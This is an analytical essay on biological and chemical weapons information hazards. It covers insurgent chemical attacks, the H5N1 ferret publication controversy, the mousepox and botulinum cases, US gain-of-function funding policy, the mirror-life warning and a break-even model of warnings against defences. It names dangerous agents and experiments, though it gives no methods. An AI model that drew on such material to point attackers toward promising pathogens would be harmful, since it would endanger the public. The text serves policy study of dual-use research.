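Terrorists and insurgents kept pursuing unconventional weapons after 2001, but they mostly turned to chemicals. In Iraq, Sunni insurgents began adding chlorine to truck bombs in October 2004. The explosions dispersed the gas and made it largely useless, and the attacks stopped in 2006 or 2007. One network also hired two chemists to make military chemical agents, but both proved incompetent.

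Islamic State got further, using chlorine and industrial chemicals from 2014 and making sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, in 2015. Leitenberg calls this the first successful synthesis of a chemical warfare agent by a non-state group since Aum made sarin. Private analysts counted 76 chemical attacks by the group up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. They attributed 28 to chlorine and 17 to mustard, and could not identify the chemical in the other 31. Leitenberg thinks these totals may be far too high, because the Syrian government and Islamic State both had reasons to exaggerate. International inspectors confirmed only a handful of the mustard attacks, and Leitenberg found no reported deaths.

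This account contains no evidence that a Western warning gave Islamic State the idea. Insurgents in the same country had used chlorine ten years earlier, and across the border the Syrian government was using chemical weapons in its civil war. Islamic State differed from earlier groups in controlling Mosul, a large city where it had money and could work undisturbed. Even so, its mustard programme seems to have depended on a single French recruit. The group also reportedly worked on botulinum in 2014 for attacks in Europe. That is the nearest thing to a new biological programme since al-Qaeda's, and it is an exception to the quiet that Leitenberg described in 2009.

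Ricin, a poison from castor beans, often appears in reports of plots. In June 2018 police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man who had produced some at home, and a German court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020. Leitenberg's earlier dismissal of all the reported al-Qaeda cases in Europe as spurious or trivial is therefore too sweeping to apply to later cases. The Cologne man had supported Islamic State, which was encouraging such attacks, so official warnings are not the most likely source of his interest. A poison that an individual can extract from a plant is also very different from the contagious or airborne germs that dominated the American warnings.

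COVID-19 showed extremists what a virus could do to modern societies more vividly than any official could have. In March 2020 the FBI's New York office alerted police that white supremacists were urging followers who caught the virus to pass it on to police officers and Jews. These appeals showed interest in using a virus as a weapon, but spreading an infection that was already everywhere required no laboratory, and the people posting such ideas had taken them from the pandemic itself. Any increase in extremist talk about germs after 2020 therefore has an obvious cause other than warnings about bioterrorism.

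### What Breivik copied

Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist, shows how old claims about a weapon can reach someone working alone. On 22 July 2011 he killed eight people in Oslo with a home-made bomb and shot dead 69 more on the island of Utøya. He had issued a manifesto of more than a thousand pages under the name Andrew Berwick. *Norway’s Anders Brevik*, by Blair, Gregg and Garbose for the Federation of American Scientists, examines the manifesto's passages on weapons of mass destruction. Breivik copied some of those on anthrax from other people's writing.

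Someone who copies a passage like that also copies its claims about how easy the weapon is to make, even if he cannot judge them and never saw the original broadcast or report. By the time a claim reaches him, it may have passed through several writers and lost all of its first author's caveats. Al-Zawahiri knew that he was repeating the enemy's opinion, but a later reader of the manifesto would not know where its claims came from.

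The passages show that Breivik was interested in anthrax, but he did not attack with it. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center says he developed his bomb through experimentation and dedication. He could test explosives on his own and see whether they worked, which Aum's biologists had never managed with germs. The copied claims may have influenced his fantasies, and they are now in a text that his admirers read. If an official corrects an exaggerated warning years later, those admirers are unlikely to see the correction.

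## Publicity about gain-of-function research and other dangerous biology

The American warnings that al-Zawahiri described were general and did not specify which organism to choose or what to do with it. Publicity about an experiment names an organism and a result, and shows that somebody has achieved it. An attacker who would not risk trying an untested idea may reconsider once a laboratory has made it work. The news is also usually true, so it fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard better than Cohen's claim about the bag of sugar does. But publicity about an experiment that took a specialist team and a secure laboratory is less likely than the general warnings to suggest that the weapon is easy to make.

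Most of the controversy concerns gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that biologists also use the term for any change that gives an organism a new property, dangerous or not. He thinks this ambiguity complicated the public debate for a decade.

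### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it often kills those who catch it. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 860 confirmed cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different type of experiment. Both had funding from the US government. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

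The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. It announced the board's advice on 20 December 2011, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

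The board could only make recommendations. Officials can classify research done in government laboratories or under government contract, but under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research should otherwise stay open as far as possible. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* had explained in 2004 why biology would be hard to police. Weapons physicists were a small community with security clearances, and cryptographers, whose leading journal printed about 20 papers a year, often showed their work to the National Security Agency voluntarily. Biologists had no such habit, and the American Society for Microbiology's journals alone published 6,000 papers a year.

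The journals' editors agreed to consider the cuts only if the government found a way to get the full results to flu researchers and health officials who needed them. While officials looked for a way to do this, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year.

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They concluded that redaction would not work, because nobody had a practical way to share the details with the right people around the world while keeping them confidential. The methods were also standard, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. The participants thought the findings would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

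The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes what had changed since December. Members had seen new data on the virus in nature, and one of the authors had made clear that his altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Security officials had given the board a classified briefing. The government had also admitted that it still had no system for restricted access.

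The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted that health agencies could do much with it soon, since viruses in nature might evolve differently. The government sided with the majority. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Did the request for secrecy make the papers famous?

Lewis and colleagues argue that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because a public row over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows bad actors which methods experts fear most. The board's plan risked creating this kind of attention hazard, since it would have hidden the data while publicising the idea that this virus could become contagious in mammals.

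The request itself became news, and the research got publicity that very few technical papers receive. Science's *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012) reported that "an uproar followed". Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the board's chair, Paul Keim, told a reporter the worst cases were "just enormous". *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes a *New York Times* editorial that warned of "an engineered doomsday". When Kawaoka's paper appeared, the virologist Vincent Racaniello said that reading it after such a long wait was "like eating again after fasting", according to Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012). *Science* then gave the virus a whole issue and dropped its subscription requirement, as the political blog emptywheel noted.

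But the alarm started before the board said anything. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the press having "a field day" with Fouchier's account of his work, in which he called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public* dates wide attention somewhat later, after the papers had gone to the journals. Either way, two reports of a more contagious form of a deadly virus in two of the world's best-known scientific journals would have made headlines even if the board had said nothing.

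Nobody seems to have measured the coverage before and after 20 December, so how much the board added to it is a guess. The board's request probably kept the story going for months and turned a scientific dispute into a political one. Most of the additional readers must have been scientists, officials and worried members of the public. They learned from the request that the American government was frightened of these papers, which is the same kind of signal that al-Zawahiri had noticed.

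Redaction would have stopped only a narrow class of attacker, those who could follow a published method but not devise one. Someone with Fouchier's skills could have filled in the gaps, and someone with no laboratory training could not have used even the complete paper. The board's dissenters worried that full publication would make misuse easier for people in between, while other scientists thought the danger negligible. Peter Doherty and Paul Thomas, in a comment summarised by BioMed Central (2012), argued that full publication would add little to an already tiny risk that anyone would turn flu into a weapon.

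### Mousepox and a toxin that seemed untreatable

In 2001, Australian researchers working on ways to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. The paper became notorious, and critics feared that somebody might alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Another group at the same institution said that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. The Australian government had allowed publication. It thought this was safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting research on smallpox drugs, since it had suggested that vaccines might not be enough.

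The mousepox paper drew harsh criticism when it came out and again in 2002, according to Petro's *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, a 2004 article in an American intelligence journal. By 2002 the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters had changed how people saw published biology, and the press was writing about several papers with possible military uses. Openness therefore did not prevent a row over mousepox, and events unrelated to the experiment prompted the second round of attention.

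In 2013, by contrast, a team left out the genetic sequence when it reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, type H. Existing antitoxins could not neutralise the toxin, and the team asked to withhold the sequence because no treatment existed. The journal agreed before the papers appeared, so there was no public dispute over a finished manuscript.

Because of the secrecy, most of the scientists who could have developed a treatment or checked the claim were also unable to do so. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Until then, withholding the data had helped to preserve an exaggerated claim, and anyone who read the papers had reason to believe that doctors could not treat the toxin. Keim later wrote that scientists who find such a danger also have an ethical duty to let others work on countering it.

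### Lewis and colleagues' three rules

Lewis and colleagues conclude from these cases that researchers should anticipate hazardous results before they do the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way disadvantages bad actors most.

Anticipating the hazard would have helped most with bird flu, because Fouchier had already described his result at a conference before the board saw the papers. To judge a planned experiment, Lewis and colleagues suggest asking what it would add to what is already widely available. If a weapon depends on several unknown steps, revealing the hardest one does the most damage, and that step may be a general technique or a practical skill rather than a striking result. They advise caution when the hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one.

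Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on the agent. Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome from the botulinum toxin would have been a new terrorist weapon, not a global disaster, because even state programmes had struggled to distribute toxins widely. They therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure. A smallpox virus that defeated the vaccine could threaten civilisation, so the mousepox paper needed a much stronger justification. Flu is the hardest case because pandemic strains also arise naturally, and the details that might help an attacker also help health officials spot them.

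Disclosure can also be partial. Lewis and colleagues mention checking who gets access, writing in language that only specialists follow easily, and not spelling out misuses that readers would have to infer for themselves. Leaving out misuses sacrifices little. Fouchier could have presented his findings without ranking the virus among the most dangerous that anyone could make, a remark that did not help surveillance. But a scientist who played down the danger would have had trouble explaining why the research mattered, and might have looked evasive when the details came out.

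The NSABB's own tests, drafted in November 2012, are narrower. The board would consider restricting a flu paper if the virus could do substantial harm, if it could do so soon, if countermeasures were inadequate, and if misuse needed little further information and no rare skills. These tests cover harm and capability, but not whether publicity might interest an attacker in the virus to begin with.

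### From a funding pause to a ban

Since 2012 American rules have mostly controlled which experiments get federal money, not which papers appear. Epstein traces them up to 2024.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies must review funded research on 15 dangerous agents if it might have any of seven worrying effects |
| February 2013 | Health department officials must approve experiments that would help H5N1 spread between mammals |
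| October 2014 | The White House pauses funding for work that would make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious |
| December 2017 | A health department framework sets conditions for funding research on enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | A single policy covers both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | An executive order suspends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
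| July 2026 | A new policy prohibits that funding |

Officials tightened the rules partly out of concern about laboratory accidents. The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, which had shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), who had both sat on the board that reviewed the flu papers, observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. The COVID-19 pandemic then made accidents an even larger concern. Tighter rules are therefore poor evidence that officials had seen terrorists take an interest in the research.

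The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven kinds of result, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, and bans federal funding for work that aims to produce them and could seriously harm society. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose funding for up to five years. For publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review. It does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

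The ban has large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. According to the 2026 policy, closing this gap will take new legislation. Giordano and DiEuliis point out in *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (2025) that American limits do not bind other countries and may even give adversaries an opportunity.

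Researchers have other complaints. The article *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, says 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. It quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear it will weaken preparations for the next outbreak. In July the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised detailed guidance within 120 days, although the policy itself allows 180.

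### Esvelt's case against identifying pandemic viruses

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the most dangerous thing scientists can publish is reliable evidence of which viruses could cause a pandemic. The skills and equipment for making viruses are spreading. In his view, ignorance is now an important protection, because nobody can tell which of the countless viruses in animals would spread among people. If scientists credibly identified one, everyone would learn of it at once. He expects this to help attackers much more than defenders, who are unlikely to develop and stockpile vaccines against a virus that has not yet infected anybody.

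This argument concerns attackers' capability as well as their interest. A general warning about viruses leaves an attacker with an enormous number of candidates, while naming one confirmed to be dangerous gives the attacker a specific target, like the broken lock at number 12 in Bostrom's example.

Esvelt's reasoning also conflicts with the thinking behind the 2013 rules. Their first condition, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was that an altered flu virus had to be one that natural evolution could produce. A virus that would never arise in nature can threaten people only through the research itself, so creating it to study the threat makes no sense. But Esvelt's reasoning implies that it is also hazardous to single out the viruses that could plausibly arise in nature. Very few experiments on pandemic potential would satisfy both him and the 2013 framework.

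Many virologists reply that dangerous changes to viruses can arise in nature whether or not scientists make them in the lab. Participants at the Geneva meeting made this case for the flu papers, saying that knowledge of the relevant changes could improve surveillance and might help with vaccines. In 2014 a group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, said that such work was essential, that researchers could do it safely, and that its unexpected results made its risks and benefits hard to calculate in advance.

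Other virologists doubt that anyone can identify a pandemic virus beforehand. In 2018 Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that governments should spend money on watching for outbreaks in people rather than trying to predict them from viruses in animals. The board's six dissenters had similar doubts about predictions from ferrets. If prediction is that unreliable, Esvelt's fear is overstated, because a published list of pandemic viruses would often mislead attackers. But the list would equally often mislead health officials who used it to guide surveillance. That removes much of the reason for compiling it, so virologists can't easily defend the work by saying its results are too uncertain to help an attacker.

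### Has any attacker responded?

There appears to be no public case of an attacker who became interested in a germ weapon because of the flu papers, the mousepox paper or the botulinum toxin. Eight months before Fouchier's talk, Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues wrote in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) that some terrorist organisations already seemed intent on exploiting the fear of infectious disease. Finding a terrorist's notes on H5N1 would not prove that the publicity had an effect unless they showed that it had changed his plans.

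The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that the publicity had no effect, because even for known programmes like al-Qaeda's and Aum's, motives came to light only by luck or after many years. If publicity about these experiments did interest one group, and one such group in ten leaves papers that reach the public, there would still be a 90% chance that we would have no record of it.

Interest in an altered virus would also leave few traces. Someone who read about the ferret experiments and gave up after seeing how much expertise they took would not have bought anything or hurt anyone. States could do more with the results, but they keep their reasons secret. Intelligence agencies also may not have known what to look for. Petro described the relationship between American security officials and life scientists in 2004 as almost nonexistent.

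The classified briefing in March 2012 is weak evidence that officials knew of no terrorist group working on the virus. The board voted to publish after hearing it, and would probably not have done so if officials had described such a group. But members had several other reasons to change their minds, and the briefing is not evidence of what happened after publication.

The publicity is unlikely to have greatly increased attackers' interest, since no attack with an altered flu virus is known to have occurred in the more than fourteen years since. A small increase in a few people's interest could easily have gone unnoticed.

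### Going public about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists deliberately drew attention to the danger of mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism built from the opposite forms. Some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health, say that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years, and that it might resist many of the body's immune defences. JCVI's press release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) adds that animals, plants and the wider environment could also be in danger.

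The authors conceded that their report "inevitably draws attention to a potentially destructive scientific development" and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. They went public because they thought well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. A private warning could hardly have reached all of those scientists, their funders and their governments.

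That reason did not apply to Cohen's broadcast, because only someone intending harm would spread anthrax over Washington. The people most likely to build a mirror bacterium were scientists who would read the warning and could decide to stop. Attackers could not use the idea for at least ten years, which gave regulators time to act. With bird flu, the argument about disclosure began after the experiments were over.

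The warning about mirror life may do harm later, if the technology matures, because everyone will know which organism biologists feared most. Most militant groups would have little use for it as a weapon, but an apocalyptic cult like Aum might find it attractive. Popular coverage has also made the idea more vivid, with titles such as *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026).

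Critics have mainly disputed how to respond to the warning. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, has argued that whole mirror organisms are still remote and that fear of them should not halt research on the molecules. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that such molecules might lead to better medicines, and making them does not require a living mirror organism. It is hard to decide how far that research can go before it makes the organism much easier to build.

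The authors won considerable agreement that mirror life should not be created. In 2025 one of them, the synthetic biologist John Glass, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" thought creating it was a very bad idea. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes scientists in other countries taking up the question. There has been less agreement on a legal ban. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes a continuing push by some scientists for a ban or heavy restrictions, and the Huxiu article said in September that researchers were divided and that no government had yet outlawed the work.

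The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. Officials probably would not have mentioned mirror organisms without the warning published 19 months earlier. In November, Nield reported progress on ways to detect mirror life, although nobody has yet made any. The warning's defensive benefits have therefore begun well before an attacker could use the idea, but the funding ban does not stop a private company or a foreign laboratory from trying to build a mirror organism.

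## Weighing added attacker interest against better defences

The scientists who warned about mirror life accepted that they might give somebody a dangerous idea, because they expected the warning to prevent much more harm than it caused. Other warnings involve the same trade-off. A warning can lead more people to pursue a weapon and still reduce the total harm, if it also persuades governments to build defences.

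### A break-even model

A simple calculation shows how good those defences would have to be. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose a warning raises the number of attempts to use a weapon by a fraction *a*, and the defences it prompts cut the expected harm from each attempt by a fraction *d*. Total expected harm is then (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) times what it would have been without the warning, so the warning reduces harm when

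(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) < 1, which is the same as *d* > *a* / (1 + *a*)

If attempts rise by 50%, say from ten to fifteen, the defences must cut the harm from each one by more than a third to reduce total harm. Only real attempts count towards *a*, not passing interest, and *d* includes only defences that governments built because of the warning.

A rise of 50% is probably at the high end for the American warnings of the 1990s. *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (Danzig, 2009) lists only three groups that had biological programmes: the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. If the warnings were the sole cause of al-Qaeda's programme, they increased the total from two to three, a rise of 50%. But al-Qaeda might have started one anyway, and the much greater alarm after 2001 seems to have produced few new programmes. The count is too small for a precise estimate, and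 a single undetected group would change the result considerably.

The formula also assumes that the defences are ready as soon as the extra attackers are. Danzig expects attackers to be faster, since a drug or vaccine against a particular germ typically takes about ten years to develop. If defences arrive *L* years into a period of *T* years, they protect people only for the remaining *T* − *L* years, so *d* shrinks to *d*(1 − *L*/*T*).

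| Rise in attempts | Cut in harm needed if defences are immediate | Cut needed if they arrive halfway through the period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

If attempts double for ten years, perfect defences that arrive after five years only bring total harm back to what it would have been without the warnings. But the extra interest may fade, as it did with the anthrax hoaxes. If attempts rise by 50% for only the first two years, they add as much harm as one ordinary year. Defences that arrive after five years then need to cut harm by only 20% over the remaining five to make up for it.

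Some of the extra attackers would otherwise have used bombs, which makes the comparison harder. A bomb with an 80% chance of killing 20 people kills 16 on average. A germ weapon with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 kills ten on average, so an attacker who switches to it kills fewer people on average, even without new defences. If the germ weapon had the same 1% chance of killing 10,000, the average would be 100, and defences would have to cut that by 84% to bring it down to the bomb's average. Whether diverting attackers from bombs to germ weapons saves lives therefore depends on the small chance that the germ weapon works, which is very hard to estimate.

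### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

The best-documented case of a warning that led to a defence is Dark Winter, an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Twelve prominent current and former officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. A biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University and two partner institutes organised the exercise. Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that they wanted to convince senior officials of the threat and "catalyze actions" against it.

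The designers deliberately made the outbreak a disaster. They studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks and used the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) repeats Leitenberg's objection that each patient infected ten others, about three times the historical average. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection when each patient infects ten others, compared with 27 when each infects three. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country, and no decision open to them could have prevented catastrophe.

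More than a hundred people, including journalists, watched the exercise, and the organisers then showed a video of it to Vice President Dick Cheney and leading members of Congress. After seeing the video, the chairman of one congressional committee asked his staff how the players had finally controlled the outbreak, and the staff told him that the players never had.

Tara O'Toole, one of Dark Winter's main designers, told the University of Pittsburgh magazine Pitt Med that it "succeeded magnificently". According to the magazine, the government ordered new vaccine within a week of her briefing Cheney in September 2001. *America scrambles for antidotes and vaccines* (Usborne, 2001) reported that the video persuaded Cheney to support buying a dose for every American. President George W. Bush agreed on 4 October, the day doctors diagnosed anthrax in a Florida man.

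On 28 November the federal health department, HHS (2001), announced a contract for 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine at $2.76 each, or about $428 million. It planned to have 286 million doses by the end of 2002 by adding 54 million from another contract and diluting 15.4 million old doses to make at least 77 million. Deliveries took longer than planned. By September 2006 the manufacturer Acambis had supplied 182.5 million doses, according to BioCentury's *Acambis, Novartis, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention infectious news* (2006). Smallpox vaccine was a familiar product, so a defence against a new germ would presumably have taken even longer.

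Dark Winter deserves only part of the credit for the smallpox vaccine orders. The government had ordered 40 million doses from Acambis in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, and it enlarged that order and brought the delivery date forward in September 2001. Cheney's aide Lewis Libby called the briefing dramatic but told the *Washington Post*, "we were well on this road already" (quoted in Scahill, *Germ Boys and Yes Men*). The big purchases came only after the September 11 attacks. Dark Winter probably helped turn a general fear of terrorism into an order for this particular vaccine.

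### How much the defences reduce harm

For smallpox, *d* could well exceed one third. The government planned to vaccinate each patient's contacts, a method that had helped eradicate the disease, and to stockpile enough vaccine for everyone in case that failed. Danzig still expected an epidemic to kill many people. He and the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, also hoped the stockpile would deter attackers. If it did, the defence would reduce the number of attempts as well as the harm from each.

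Stockpiles give less protection against anthrax, because people typically need drugs within about 48 hours of an attack. Danzig notes that testing air samples and confirming an attack may take 24 of those hours. Stockpiled antibiotics are therefore of little use unless the city has practised handing them out.

Attackers can also choose something the government has not prepared for. Federal plans in 2009 called for about half a billion doses of drugs and vaccines against a short list of diseases. Danzig compared this to strengthening the forts on the Maginot Line, the French defences that German forces went around in 1940. In the model, *d* is the share of attempts that the defences cover, multiplied by the fraction of harm they prevent in those attempts. Defences that halve the harm from two-thirds of attempts give a *d* of one third, and any attacker who picks an unlisted germ lowers *d*.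 *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that Project BioShield, the main federal programme for buying such drugs and vaccines, had added 11 products to the emergency stockpile, but that people still debated its success.

Better surveillance depends less on guessing the right germ. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a January 2002 bioterrorism bill that provided $2.9 billion, of which $1.1 billion went to preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment and hired staff, though the surge in spending was brief. These improvements also help with natural outbreaks. During a hepatitis A outbreak in Pittsburgh, doctors used a network built to spot biological attacks.

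Laboratory security rules reduce an attacker's chance of getting a dangerous strain. The United States tightened its controls after the anthrax letters, but only 25 countries told a United Nations committee in 2008 that they checked the reliability of staff who handled such materials. Danzig thought controls could slow the spread of biological weapons but not stop it, because many pathogens also exist in nature.

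Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, a defence that becomes more useful as the technology spreads. A specialist quoted in *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks screening would catch an order for a well-known virus, but says the government withholds some of the sequences it considers dangerous from the people who check orders. Secrecy meant to limit attackers' interest can therefore also weaken defences.

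Nobody can responsibly combine these measures into one figure. The smallpox stockpile probably passes the 50% test, but few terrorists could get the virus. Defences against germs that are easier to get depend much more on quick detection and local organisation, and no large attack has tested them.

### The case that the money was misspent

Even when a warning passes the break-even test, the defences it prompts may still be a poor use of money. If attempts rise by 50% and defences halve the harm from each, total harm falls by a quarter. Suppose the defences cost $5 billion a year. If attacks would otherwise have killed an average of 100 people a year, the defences save 25 lives a year at $200 million each. If the average would have been 10,000, they save 2,500 lives a year at $2 million each. Critics and supporters of biodefence disagree mainly about how many people attacks would otherwise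 kill.

Leitenberg thinks the risk of bioterrorism is very low. Bioterrorism had killed five Americans by 2009, while influenza killed about 36,000 a year on average. The US government had still spent roughly $1 billion since 2002 on vaccines and drugs against anthrax. He argued that much of the money for such products should have gone to a factory able to make pandemic flu vaccine for the whole population. The number of licensed US vaccine manufacturers had fallen from 26 in 1967 to six in 2005, and ordinary vaccines were running short. David Koplow, a law professor whom Leitenberg quotes, called the bioterrorism programme mostly wasteful and said it distracted agencies from diseases such as AIDS and tuberculosis.

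Leitenberg also thinks the research institutes, contractors and federal offices that benefited from the spending became a constituency for further alarm. The terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman described bioterrorism as "becoming a cash cow". These groups' financial interest gives officials a good reason to seek an independent estimate of the threat, though it does not make the groups' warnings false. According to Leitenberg, the government did not carry out a comprehensive threat assessment even when it greatly increased spending in fiscal 2002.

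Some of the biodefence money also helped protect against other diseases. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes programmes, supported by both parties, for epidemics, accidents and disasters as well as terrorism. The federal preparedness office, ASPR, has since widened its planning further, and its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) covers accidental releases and new natural pathogens along with the older terrorist threats. This weakens the claim that biodefence money was wasted, though a government worried about epidemics could have paid for such work without alarming people about terrorism.

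The spending may also have created new dangers. By 2007 the United States had almost 1,400 high-containment laboratories, and each one gives more people access to dangerous germs. Leitenberg argues that the FBI's identification of Bruce Ivins as the anthrax sender fundamentally changed the understanding of where the main risk lay. Very few laboratory workers would ever attempt an attack, but even a few could raise both the number of attempts and the average harm they cause.

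However, Ivins is weak evidence that the expansion had that effect, because he was working with anthrax long before the biodefence boom. His case shows that an insider can be dangerous, but not how much the additional laboratories increased the risk. That depends partly on how well the laboratories check their staff.

### Alarm, openness and quiet warnings

Leitenberg considers alarm a danger in itself because it attracts attackers, as he believes it attracted al-Qaeda. The political scientist John Mueller (2005) gives a different reason in *Simplicity and Spook*, arguing that overreaction can do the economic and social damage that terrorists want but cannot cause by themselves. This argument would hold even if warnings did not interest any terrorists. In *The Dangers of Alarmism*, Mueller says that every foreign threat accepted as significant in recent decades has been exaggerated. He accepts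 that biological weapons could in theory kill hundreds of thousands of people, but stresses how difficult they are to deploy and control.

Neither man's argument implies that experts should say nothing about these weapons. Leitenberg published detailed assessments of biological weapons for decades and wanted governments to pay more attention to states' programmes and to influenza. Alan Pearson, who reviewed one of Leitenberg's books in *Bioweapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), agreed that loud claims of inevitable catastrophe promote "malevolent interest". But Pearson thought Leitenberg had paid too little attention to how advances in biology might help terrorists, and favoured preparing for some unlikely attacks if their consequences would be extreme.

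People who favour openness emphasise how many people have to act for a defence to work. Danzig points out that federal scientists run the sensors, private companies make the drugs, and cities and states distribute them. Each part is nearly useless without the others. A private briefing can persuade a vice president to buy vaccine, but it cannot train hospital staff nationwide. Public discussion also lets outsiders challenge bad assumptions, such as the rate of spread in Dark Winter.

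Advocates of quiet warnings would tell only the people able to fix a problem. The Dark Winter exercise gives them some support. According to Pitt Med, few people heard about the exercise at first, and it had its greatest influence through a White House briefing. Danzig generally wants officials and the public to know more about bioterrorism, but he thinks the government should classify exercises about germs it has no treatment for, because such exercises could encourage or guide attackers.

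In the model, if a public warning raises attempts by 50% but produces defences that halve the harm from each, total harm falls by 25%. A quiet warning that adds no attempts does better only if it cuts harm by more than 25%. Quiet warnings therefore suit a weakness that a few officials or one company can repair. They are much less suitable when thousands of people must change what they do, or when attackers already know about the weapon.

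### How far specialists disagree

80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity specialists, including government policymakers, researchers and grantmakers, and published 11 anonymous answers. The answers show that experienced specialists disagree about almost every part of the trade-off. 80,000 Hours chose people it trusted, so the answers don't indicate how common each view is in the field.

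Expert 11 worries most about attention hazards and would speak publicly only when there is no other way to reach the people who need to know. The expert wants the field to recruit more experts but never to become a popular movement. The expert also compares biological risks to the atomic bomb, whose possibility was a closely guarded secret in the early 1940s. This comparison suits a new type of weapon better than a well-known one like anthrax.

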